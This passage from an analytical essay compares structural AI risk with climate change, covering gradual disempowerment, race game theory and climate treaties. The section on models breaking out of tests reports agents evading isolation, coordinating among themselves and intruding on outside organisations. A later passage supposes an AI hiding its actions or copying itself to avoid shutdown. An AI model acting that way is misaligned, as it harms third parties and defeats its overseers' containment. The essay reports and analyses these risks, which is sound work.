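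Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the argument beyond companies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and people create culture and pass it on. If AI can do all this more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests. Changes in one area can then speed up changes in another, as when companies that profit from automation lobby for laws that encourage more of it.

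Nobody can test this directly yet, but oil-rich countries offer a partial test. A government that relies on oil revenue needs its citizens' taxes and labour less than other governments do. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that reliance on oil exports tended to make them less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. They argued that weak states may come to depend on oil because they have few other industries. Even if Ross is right, his result doesn't mean that citizens lose all power.

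Good advice to each person may not be enough to prevent the loss of control these accounts describe. One objection is that people would still own the companies and vote in elections, and that an AI system that really did what its owner wanted would warn her if she was losing control. But a driver in 1990 could get good advice about the quickest way to work and still have no way to stop the climate from warming. Likewise, an investor whose AI system warns her about automation may keep her shares, because selling them would cost her money and change nothing.

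A harder objection is that the early stages of a dangerous handover look just like useful automation. A company that lets software schedule deliveries, for example, hasn't lost control of anything important. The argument is weakest here because Christiano, Critch and Kulveit don't give a clear point at which delegation becomes hard to reverse. Without one, it is difficult to say what evidence would prove them wrong.

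### Has it happened yet?

Some sceptics think people will have time to notice such problems and adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, point out that a new capability has little economic effect until companies have built products around it, reorganised their work and dealt with regulation. They apply this mainly to jobs, but it is also a reason to doubt that people will hand decisions to AI quickly. A hospital, for example, would have to make similar changes before it could let AI run its wards.

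Slow adoption offers less protection against other dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A frontier developer that uses a new model in its own research doesn't have to either, which is why Anthropic's 14-day wait is relevant. German petrol stations also needed little reorganisation to let software set their prices.

Also, time helps only if people use it. In the one clinical study mentioned earlier, clinicians became worse at finding tumours on their own after a few months of working with AI. A hospital could have them practise without it, but only if somebody measured their skill and the hospital was willing to pay for the slower work.

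The sceptics have some support from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study. AI agents are systems that can carry out tasks with software tools, such as sending emails or editing files. Stein describes their structural risks as "mostly theoretical" and says they have not yet materialised. These risks include many financial agents withdrawing money at once and causing a bank run, or agents flooding emergency lines with calls.

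His judgement is a remark in the background section and doesn't come from his data. He counted 177,436 publicly available tools and used downloads to estimate how much people used them, but these figures can't show whether the agents caused a bank run. His judgement is also about agents, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence about petrol stations, where much simpler software set the prices.

Stein did measure how much agents can now do. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use going to tools that act on the world, rather than read or analyse information, rose from 27% to 65%. Most of these action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast. The share of new tool packages that developers built with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

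These figures show that people are rapidly delegating work to AI, mostly in software development, which accounts for 90% of downloads. They don't show that anyone has lost control, so the gradual loss of control remains a forecast on present evidence. A programmer who lets an agent edit files can still read the changes and undo them. Download counts also don't measure how often people use a tool or whether they check the results.

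### Models that broke out of their tests

Several events in 2026 are harder to classify. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all said since July that models did things during testing that their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some models reached the internet and intruded on outside sites, so far without serious consequences.

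In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes intrusions during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly.

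Each of these incidents, taken alone, was an accident. The models behaved in ways their developers did not intend, and each developer could have prevented its own incident with better containment. This is true even of the OpenAI case, which involved 700 agents. Stopping any one of them would have made little difference, but OpenAI ran them all and could have shut them all down.

These incidents may be structural, because similar things happened to four competing companies within a few months. If each had skimped on containment to keep up with the others, more careful managers at one company would have prevented one incident but left the other companies under the same pressure. But the companies also train their models in similar ways, and a shared technical weakness could produce the same pattern even without competition.

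To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know why the containment was weak. If they found emails in which an engineer asked for another month to secure a test and a manager refused because a competitor was about to release a model, that would be good evidence of a structural cause. A mistake that nobody noticed would point to an ordinary accident. Anthropic has since moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and plans to move more than 100 others. The company evidently now thinks this work needs more people, but that doesn't show whether competition was why it had fewer before.

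## Where does the comparison between fossil fuels and AI break down?

How badly the comparison breaks down depends on the claim it supports. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes only the modest claim that a technology can do harm when nobody misuses it and it behaves as intended. One real case proves this, so no difference between coal and AI can refute it. In *What we're missing*, Justin uses fossil fuels to support a bolder suggestion, that people who focus on misuse and misalignment may overlook a slower danger.

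Krueger makes the strongest claim, that the "large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and without accounting for harm to others, because he thinks this happens by default with any technology that can do large external harm, unless governments regulate it. Krueger thinks even the stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, are full of races and of teams that cut corners when they should know better.

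Krueger doesn't explain how he arrived at a "large majority", and counting couldn't settle it, because one catastrophe can have both structural and other causes. A more debatable claim would be that, for most of the ways AI might ruin the world, changing incentives would reduce the danger more than improving engineering or stopping people who intend harm. That claim depends on AI resembling fossil fuels in some detail, so differences between the two could weaken it much more than they could weaken Krueger's.

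### Nothing to count in tonnes

Climate scientists have thermometers, satellites and ice cores, which The Ethics Centre, an Australian charity, sees as an important difference between climate change and AI. Anyone can add a tonne of CO2 from a coal plant to a tonne from a car and estimate their combined warming.

Some harms from AI have units too, such as the extra margin at a German petrol station. But there is no unit for adding that margin to a clinician's lost skill, or for measuring how much closer one more model brings the world to catastrophe. Regulators can measure the computing power a company uses to train a model, as the EU does, but this measures the company's effort, not the harm. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that researchers haven't even agreed on a definition of *superintelligence*, the technology in many of the worst scenarios.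 Their paper uses the word for AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field.

The science of AI's effects is also less settled than climate science. Climate scientists still disagree about the speed and amount of warming but not about whether it is real, according to *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*. Dahlgren argues in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that people understand the effects of very advanced AI less well. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* goes too far in calling AI's effects unknowable. It argues that predicting a technology's effects requires knowing which technology is coming, and that anyone who knew this could probably build it right away. But the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and he saw long before anyone could build a bomb that the reaction might make one possible.

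Researchers studying AI risk mostly have surveys instead of measurements. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disaster on the largest scale. They draw on this and other surveys to put the chance that a race to superintelligence ends in catastrophe at 15%. Surveys can't establish whether informed people's worries are correct. President Johnson's advisers were also unsure how much warming to expect, but they had Keeling's record of carbon dioxide building up.

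This weakens Krueger's claim most. The fossil-fuel example persuades people because they can check every step from the fuel to the warming, but most of the steps from competition between AI companies to human extinction still rest on argument. Justin's warning still holds, and may even be slightly stronger, because a harm that nobody can measure is easy to overlook.

### Billions of emitters and a few developers

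The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes several ways a technology could devastate civilisation. In one, a few powerful actors each have the ability and a reason to cause the devastation, as when a government fears that its enemy will launch nuclear weapons first. In another, a great many actors each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up.

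Burning fossil fuels is plainly a case of many small contributions, while a race to superintelligence involves a few powerful actors. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect only states with large data centres, chip factories and AI companies to be able to build it, which means the United States with its allies and possibly China. Roussel and colleagues model the race with two players for the same reason. (Katzke and Futerman note that this could change if developers learned to use far less computing power or to spread the work over many small sites.)

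This difference is partly good news, because two governments can negotiate more easily than 190. But emissions also add up in a way that AI risk may not. No single coal plant can cause or prevent global warming. A single AI developer may likewise be unable to prevent a catastrophe, because others would carry on, but it may be able to cause one alone. If nine of ten emitters stop, warming slows to about a tenth of its former rate, whereas the one AI developer left after nine others stop may still build the dangerous system, though perhaps later.

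The comparison with fossil fuels is strongest for AI risks that arise when thousands of firms decide separately whether to let software set their prices or do their managers' work. Krueger, however, is writing about existential risk, which people more often picture as a race between a few developers.

### Years instead of centuries

An article in Resources, a magazine about environmental economics, calls AI "climate change on steroids". The greatest risks from climate change lie decades or centuries away, while some AI experts warn of catastrophe within several years. Google DeepMind's safety paper counts a risk as structural only if people have plenty of time to counteract it, so an AI race that ends within a few years would not qualify.

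AI's speed leaves less time to learn and make laws. Four decades passed between Callendar's paper and the Charney report, and governments still did little. But a politician who ignores a danger five years away might have to live through it, whereas most of the harm from ignoring the climate falls on people who can't vote yet. Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, compares the two risks on eight attributes, including scientific certainty, timing and accountability, and concludes that climate change might be the harder long-term problem to govern because the conflict between generations is more evident.

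That conclusion is reasonable if people believe the warning. A danger five years away won't motivate people who think it is imaginary, and with AI there may be nothing comparable to slowly rising temperatures to change their minds.

### Fuel has no goals

Warming largely stops when people stop emitting CO2, and fossil fuels don't resist being phased out. But an AI system that pursued goals of its own might hide what it was doing or copy itself elsewhere, so shutting down the company that built it might not stop it.

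This difference also affects the wording of the standard example. Petrol warms the planet even when it works exactly as its makers intend. Similarly, if both sides fought a war with AI, people might die in the crossfire even though every system followed orders. Steven Byrnes accepted in his exchange with Krueger that neither side need be a villain. That case would resemble fossil fuels quite closely. An AI that escaped its developers' control would not resemble them, because the technology would have failed.

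Krueger doesn't think a failure of this kind counts against his view, and says structural risks can include AI that gets out of control. The disagreement is over why developers would build such a system. Byrnes had drawn a chart that separated the problem of whether one careful team could build a very capable AI safely from the problem of whether everyone else would follow the same safe procedure. Krueger objected that Byrnes was assuming someone would write the procedure, when people could agree not to build dangerous systems at all.

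One of Bostrom's examples helps to decide such cases. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it wouldn't. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of ignition, which would have taken ten more years to rule out. The leaders of the American bomb project would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. If the atmosphere had then caught fire, Bostrom would blame a failure of coordination, even though nobody intended the fire. He would call it bad luck only if the leaders would have gone ahead even without a rival, because they wrongly thought the benefits outweighed the risk.

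By the same standard, an AI that escapes control is a structural disaster if its developers would have waited had they been able to trust one another. If they would have released it anyway because their tests had convinced them it was safe, better tests would have helped more than better incentives. Krueger's claim therefore holds despite this difference only if most developers who lose control of an AI would have been uneasy beforehand. That may well be true, but we can't learn it from the history of fossil fuels.

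### A race that can destroy the winner

The most important difference is what each actor gains by holding back. Suppose two countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 15, and each cut saves each country 10 in damage. Country A is 5 better off not cutting, whatever country B does. This is the collective action problem again, which game theorists call a *prisoner's dilemma* when there are two players.

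Now suppose the same two countries can race to build superintelligence. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, analyses a race of this kind. If the winner's system stays under control, the winner's payoff is 10 and the loser's is −10. If the system escapes control, the payoff is −90 for each country, including the winner. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. If neither races, nothing changes.

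The table gives country A's payoff in the emissions game and in the race, for a 5% and a 20% chance that the winner's system causes disaster. For example, if A races alone and the chance of disaster is 20%, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10.

| What the countries do | Emissions | Race, 5% danger | Race, 20% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A holds back | −5 | −14 | −26 |
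| Only B holds back | 10 | 5 | −10 |
| Neither holds back | 0 | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma like the emissions game, because A should race whether or not B does. At 20%, A should race if B does, since −18 is better than −26. But if B holds back, A should too, since 0 is better than −10. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both stable, because each country does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

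The change happens where racing alone stops being worthwhile:

danger needed = value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of disaster)

Here the threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%. The danger would have to exceed 50% if a disaster were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it were 99 times as bad.

A country racing to build AI suffers the disaster in full, while a country that emits CO2 bears only a share of the damage, which was a hundredth in the earlier game with 100 countries. Belief in the danger can still persuade an emitter to cut, but in that game the damage would have to be nearly ten times greater before a selfish country cut on its own. A racing country also ignores harm to everyone else, which is why a dilemma remains when the risk of disaster is 5%. Above 10%, however, its own survival is reason enough to stop, provided the other country stops too.

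### Disagreement and mistrust instead of free-riding

If both countries put the danger at 20% but don't trust each other, they may still race. In the example, A should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that B will too. If the danger is 12%, just above the threshold, A needs to be 81% sure. If the harm to A from losing the race were 30 instead of 10, the chance required at 20% danger would rise from 44% to 62%. Fear of B winning can't make A break a pause that it is sure B is keeping, but it can make A much less willing to pause when it is unsure about B.

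Katzke and Futerman give an example of such fear. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. China's building it would end in either loss of control or China's complete dominance. A government that regards those two outcomes as equally bad will build superintelligence, even though it would rather nobody did.

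Disagreement can cause a race even without any such suspicion. If A puts the danger at 20% and B puts it at 5%, B will race whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too, although it estimates its own expected payoff at −18. A treaty won't stop B from racing unless it changes B's payoffs or someone persuades B that the danger is higher.

This can change the result of the one-actor test. Suppose A stops first, B can see this, and A can't quickly start again. In the emissions game, B takes the 10 and keeps emitting. In the race at 20%, B also stops, so a single country could have prevented the disaster, and the risk would fail the test. The risk remains structural only if B doubts the danger, can't see what A is doing, or doesn't believe that A's pause will last.

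Such doubts become more likely as the number of rivals grows. If A has only one rival, and that rival has an 80% chance of sharing A's fears, A's example will probably persuade it. If A has five such rivals, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them share A's fears is only 33%. A race among a few companies and countries could therefore be structural even when a race between two well-informed states is not.

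### How far to trust the second game

The numbers in these examples are invented, so they can show only what would follow from certain beliefs. Other models lead to similar conclusions from different assumptions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AI that matches people across most tasks. The countries choose only whether to hurry.

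If either country hurries, the added risk harms both. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating a hasty one. Hurrying against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. If the harm to each country is below 24, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 24, the countries can both stay careful as long as each expects the other to.

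But AI companies also earn money before the technology arrives. Abraham and colleagues include these earnings in a version of the model where each country picks a speed and keeps to it until the technology arrives. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that it arrives, and that hurrying earns an extra 2 in every year that it doesn't. The shared cost then has to exceed 42, rather than 24, for mutual care to be stable. AI companies are already in the position of the steelmaker who would lose customers by cutting emissions, whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence. Everyday competition over safety testing may therefore resemble the fossil-fuel case more than the race between states does.

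A race also has an end, which makes punishment less useful than in a climate agreement, where countries that cheat must deal with the others again next year. In a version of the RAND model where countries can react to each other's past choices, the threat of retaliation supports restraint well when the technology seems far off. It works less well when the technology seems close, because a country that cheats may win before anyone can retaliate.

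Katzke and Futerman start from what supporters of a race to superintelligence already believe, that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They don't try to establish that superintelligence is coming or that it would be dangerous. They argue that if it were that powerful, it would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, be disastrous to lose control of, and give whoever ran it power over their own country. This is a strong argument against people who want to race for military dominance, but it has less force against someone who expects gradual progress and ordinary profits.

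Roussel and colleagues also consider the case where one country is well ahead. The leader may then prefer to stop because it has a lot to lose and would probably win anyway, while the country behind keeps racing because the leader's pause is its only chance to catch up. They admit that a pause currently looks rational only in limited circumstances. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Readers can inspect its assumptions, but the results depend heavily on setting the danger at 15%.

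All these models treat a country as one person. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. For such a leader, the gain from winning could be nearly as large as the loss from a disaster, and the chance of disaster would have to approach 50% before stopping became attractive. The post's author doubted that governments think this way but thought the heads of AI companies might, which would make them the somewhat selfish people whom Krueger blames.

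A race is stable in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, so seeing companies race doesn't reveal which game they are in. Their promises are slightly more informative. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' restraint, but not to hold back alone against a close and careless competitor. A player in a stag hunt would make this promise, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma could also make it and would have a reason to break it.

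The incentives therefore seriously weaken the strong claim, at least for races in which the danger is high. Such a race can still be structural, but the main obstacles are disagreement and mistrust. In the emissions game, by contrast, two governments could agree completely about the danger, trust each other's figures, and still not cut emissions.

### Worse global warming

Even if the incentives were the same, they wouldn't determine how bad the harm could get. Krueger is writing about human extinction or something comparable, while fossil fuels have so far warmed the world by less than 1.5°C.

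Bostrom tries to close this gap with a thought experiment he calls "worse global warming". He imagines that the climate had turned out to be several times more sensitive to CO2, so that people faced 15°C or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. Fossil fuels might also have been cheaper and more plentiful, and clean energy harder to develop. Many people would still have had ordinary reasons to drive cars and cut down trees, but the slight damage from each act would have added up to ruin. He counts an outcome as ruin if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or the loss of over half of world output for more than a decade.

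The thought experiment convincingly shows that a driver's reasons for making a trip don't depend on how sensitive the climate is, so nothing in those reasons keeps the total damage small. But people would probably have noticed the greater warming. If each tonne had warmed the planet five times as much, emissions up to 2019 would have caused about 5.4°C of warming instead of 1.08°C, and governments would have had far stronger reasons to act early. The scenario therefore depends heavily on another of Bostrom's conditions. He suggests that the gas might first build up without much visible harm, and that temperatures might then shoot up. He also thinks it may be necessary to assume that nobody could cool the planet artificially.

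Few researchers think the real climate is that dangerous. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in 1,000 from climate change and about one in ten from AI that escapes human control. These were his own rough judgements, not results from a model. Ord counted only the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, so the chance of ruin by Bostrom's lower standard must be higher, possibly much higher.

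In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had badly neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including the collapse of societies worldwide. They named famine, extreme weather, war and disease as ways warming might kill on a huge scale. They proposed a research programme and did not estimate how likely these outcomes were. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that some of the emissions scenarios behind the argument were implausibly high. Kemp and colleagues maintained that catastrophic risks were plausible and deserved study.

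Kemp (2023) later argued that many ecological risks look worse the more scientists learn about them. His best evidence is that successive IPCC reports have changed their assessment of five "reasons for concern", such as extreme weather and abrupt, irreversible change. This is good evidence that a given amount of warming does more damage than scientists once expected, but it doesn't follow that the damage could end civilisation.

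The sceptics' best argument comes from economics. A commenter on *The most important climate change uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that nobody who has tried to estimate the total cost of climate change finds that it would come close to halving world output. The commenter also notes that living standards rose while the world warmed by nearly a degree after 1980. Even on Bilal and Känzig's unusually high estimate that each degree lowers output by 12%, it would take at least four degrees of warming to make output half of what it would have been without warming, not half of today's.

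Such estimates extrapolate from the modest warming of the past, so they may miss wars or several harvests failing at once. The economist Martin Weitzman concluded from this uncertainty that even a small chance of a bad enough outcome can justify a strong response, and Resources also applies this reasoning to AI. It is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the outcome is likely.

According to a comment under *Climate change problem profile*, essentially no serious researcher sees a significant chance that warming will kill everyone directly, and the dispute is over indirect effects, such as making other catastrophes more likely. If warming helped cause a nuclear war, ordinary driving and heating would have contributed to it, but somebody would also have had to launch the weapons.

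The fossil-fuel case is therefore firm evidence that structural harm can be very large and last for centuries, but only weak evidence that it can be catastrophic by Bostrom's standard. The lack of a clear historical example doesn't show that such harm is impossible, since no one would have survived to record it. But anyone who thinks competition over AI could end in extinction has to explain how AI would cause it, because the history of fossil fuels doesn't show this.

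## What reduces a risk of this kind?

When no single actor can remove a harm by behaving better, a remedy has to change the incentives of many actors, preferably all at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think such coordinated change is often the most effective policy against a structural risk, and sometimes the only one. For example, a steelmaker that is alone in cutting its emissions loses customers, but if every steelmaker has to pay for emissions, the one that cuts them most cheaply gains customers.

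### Putting a price on emissions

A carbon price makes emitters pay for each tonne of CO2, through a tax or through permits sold from a limited supply. Suppose the steelmaker can avoid a tonne of CO2 for $100, and emitting it costs $110. Cutting emissions now saves $10 a tonne. The steelmaker doesn't have to care about the climate, and its domestic rivals face the same price.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough review of whether carbon pricing reduces emissions. It combines 80 studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes. Each study compared actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the price. In 17 of the schemes, the price reduced emissions by a statistically significant amount, ranging from 5% to 21%.

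Those figures are probably a little too high, because journals prefer to publish studies that find a clear effect. When Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues kept only the results with adequate statistical power, the range fell to between 4% and 15%, and the average reduction fell from 10.4% to 6.8%. Almost half of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but leaving them out barely changed the average.

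Schemes with higher carbon prices didn't achieve larger cuts. China's pilot schemes reduced emissions by about 13% with prices below $8 a tonne, while British Columbia's tax averaged $18 and reduced them by about 5%. Cuts were probably cheaper in China, which also had fewer existing policies encouraging them. A scheme for power stations in the north-eastern United States cut emissions by 21% at only $3 a tonne, but it began just as shale drilling made natural gas cheap, which may explain some of the reduction.

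Within one country, a higher carbon price should still reduce fuel use more than a lower one. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues cite reviews in which a 1% rise in the price of fuel eventually reduces its use by 0.31% to 0.85%. A carbon price of $100 a tonne adds about 23 cents to a litre of petrol. If petrol costs $1.50 a litre, this raises its price by about 15%, so people would eventually use about 5% to 13% less.

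Carbon pricing reduces emissions, but at the prices governments have tried, it does far too little to stop warming. If every country permanently cut its emissions by 7%, the planet would warm about 7% more slowly. Much higher prices might do a lot more, especially where good substitutes exist, but fewer than ten studies cover schemes with an average price above $30. A national price also does not cut other countries' emissions.

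### What the ozone treaty got right

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of a successful environmental treaty. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. According to *Ozone layer recovery is on track, helping avoid global warming by 0.5°C*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. According to the 2022 assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over the Antarctic by about 2066. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, though the hole's size in any one year also depends on the weather.

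The United States had unusually good reasons to act. In the 1970s it accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports the government's own estimates from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| What the United States could do | Cost | Benefit to Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Cut CFCs alone | 21 | 1,373 |
| Cut CFCs under the treaty | 21 | 3,575 |

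Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer, and the forecast ran to 2165, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But even if the estimated benefit of acting alone was ten times too high, the benefit would still have been more than six times the cost. In terms of the earlier game with 100 countries, the United States gained more from its own CFC cuts than they cost, so it had no reason to free-ride. It still wanted a treaty, because acting alone would have brought less than half of the possible benefit.

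Few companies had to change for CFCs to be phased out, and *The Success and Failure of the Montreal Protocol*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that CFCs were only one of their many products. An oil company, by contrast, has little left to sell without fossil fuels. American CFC manufacturers began to support controls in 1986, apparently because they had made progress on substitutes.

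The treaty then gave other countries reasons to join. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes two. Members may not trade CFCs or products containing them with countries outside the treaty. Rich countries also pay poorer members' compliance costs. By July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion, very little for a global problem. Poorer countries also got extra time to comply. According to the International Science Council, all 142 developing countries had phased out CFCs and several related chemicals by 2010.

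Members never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because a ban would also have protected their own manufacturers from competitors outside the treaty. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified at first, but they included all the major producers. A country that stayed out would therefore have been cut off from most of the market.

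Public alarm seems to have mattered less than one might expect. In the 1970s, American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half after warnings about CFCs. But in a poll taken a few months after the United States signed the treaty, ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, according to Dialogue Earth.

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down HFCs too, and WMO expects this to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

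### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had fewer advantages. It required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, and set no limits for developing countries. Sunstein cites a prominent estimate that it would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought Americans only $12 billion in benefits. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefit would have been close to zero. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

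Those figures depend on old estimates of climate damage. A more recent estimate is $185 per tonne emitted. If damage is proportional to income, a country with a quarter of the world economy, such as the United States, would lose about $46 from each tonne it emits. It would therefore gain from any cut that costs less than $46 per tonne, even if no other country cut its emissions, so it has much less reason to refuse than it had in 1997.

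Barrett argues that a climate treaty must attract countries, make them comply and demand large cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. Under its penalty for non-compliance, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too many was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country negotiated its own limit for that period, so it could cancel the penalty by insisting on a limit 130 tonnes higher. Canada promised to cut its emissions by 6%, but in 2005 they were 25% above their 1990 level, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2011.

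The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced imposed targets with ones that countries set for themselves. Countries have to submit a new target every five years and report on their progress, but they face no penalty for missing a target. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, well above the 1.5°C limit. That is lower than many forecasts made before the agreement. But wind and solar power became much cheaper over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement.

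### Border charges and climate clubs

A country with a carbon price can protect its companies by charging importers too. If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of CO2 and the carbon price is €80 per tonne, the importer pays €160. Foreign steelmakers then gain no advantage in that market from polluting without charge. The European Union began charging importers of steel, cement, fertiliser and some other goods in this way in January 2026, and is phasing the charge in until 2034.

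The EU deducts any carbon price the foreign producer has paid at home. A government whose steelmakers export to Europe can therefore let the EU collect the €160, or tax carbon itself and keep the money. That gives it a financial reason to introduce a carbon price. In the simulations that Branger and Quirion reviewed, border charges reduced average leakage from 14% to 6%.

Barrett warns that border charges can prevent leakage without ending free-riding, since a country still pays nothing for emissions from goods it doesn't export. The charges are also hard to calculate, because making two identical steel beams in the same country may have produced very different emissions.

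A *climate club* goes further by penalising countries that stay out. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed that members adopt a common carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, however those goods were made. In his model, only a treaty with very small emissions cuts could last without tariffs. Modest tariffs could keep a large club together, but this became much harder as the target carbon price rose.

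The game with 100 countries shows how such a club would work. Cutting leaves a country 8.5 worse off, whatever the others do. Now suppose each member's tariffs cost an outsider 0.5:

gain from joining = 0.5 × number of members − 8.5

With 10 members, a country that joins loses 3.5, so it stays out. With 18 members, it gains 0.5, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. The tariffs have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which both a full club and no club can last. The difficulty is reaching 18 members, and if tariffs cost outsiders only 0.1 per member, the club would need 86.

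Large economies count for more than one member each, so in practice a few of them could start a club, as the major producers did with CFCs. But tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett notes that harsher threats are usually less believable, and that countries that consider the club unfair may retaliate and start a trade war.

### Making the alternative cheaper

Governments can also make it worthwhile to cut fossil fuel use, even without a treaty, by subsidising substitutes while they are still expensive. Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper each time total production has doubled, so after ten doublings they cost about a tenth as much.

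Germany paid for some of the early doublings in solar capacity. From 2000 it guaranteed high prices to anyone who sold solar power to the grid, and Chinese companies built factories to supply the panels. Germany now emits less than 2% of the world's fossil CO2, so it could do little for the climate by cutting its own emissions. But by helping to make solar power cheap, it gave other countries a financial reason to choose solar over fossil fuels.

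The Global Carbon Project's figures show the effect. Total CO2 emissions, including those from land use, have grown by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before.

But solar, wind and electric vehicles still meet only about two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, which isn't enough to make fossil fuel use fall. Coal and gas still meet much of the rest. The projected 0.4% fall in fossil emissions in 2026 is due in large part to the Iran conflict. Oil causes about a third of fossil CO2, so the projected 1.9% fall in oil emissions takes about 0.6% off the total. Without that fall, total emissions would rise slightly.

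Coal emissions are still rising, by 0.6%, and India's emissions are up 4.4%. The Global Carbon Project concludes that clean energy isn't yet growing fast enough to secure a lasting decline in emissions. Corinne Le Quéré, one of the project's researchers, thinks faster growth in clean energy could start global emissions falling within a few years. That seems possible, because the gap between two-thirds and all of the growth is no longer very large.

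### When governments change their minds

Any policy that depends on a government can end when the government changes. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after introducing it. British Columbia dropped its carbon tax on consumers in 2025, after 17 years. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

The possibility of repeal weakens a policy even while it is in force. Suppose a company is considering a cleaner furnace that will last 20 years, and expects a 10% chance each year that politicians will abolish the carbon price. On average, the carbon price will last for fewer than nine of those 20 years, so the company will give it less than half the weight it would give a permanent price.

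Barrett thinks this is one reason Montreal worked better than Kyoto, since its cuts were permanent and Kyoto's lasted only five years. Subsidies for new technology have a similar advantage. A later government can stop paying for solar panels, but other countries will still know how to make them cheaply. The owners of panels already on roofs also have good reason to keep using them, so lock-in can help solar as it has long helped coal.

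### Who should act on AI?

In *Resources*, an energy researcher complains that many good climate policies, including carbon prices, are going unused in the United States, and asks whether the same will happen to AI policy. Some climate remedies also don't transfer directly to AI. For example, governments can't tax AI risk the way they can tax carbon emissions, because no one knows how to measure that risk.

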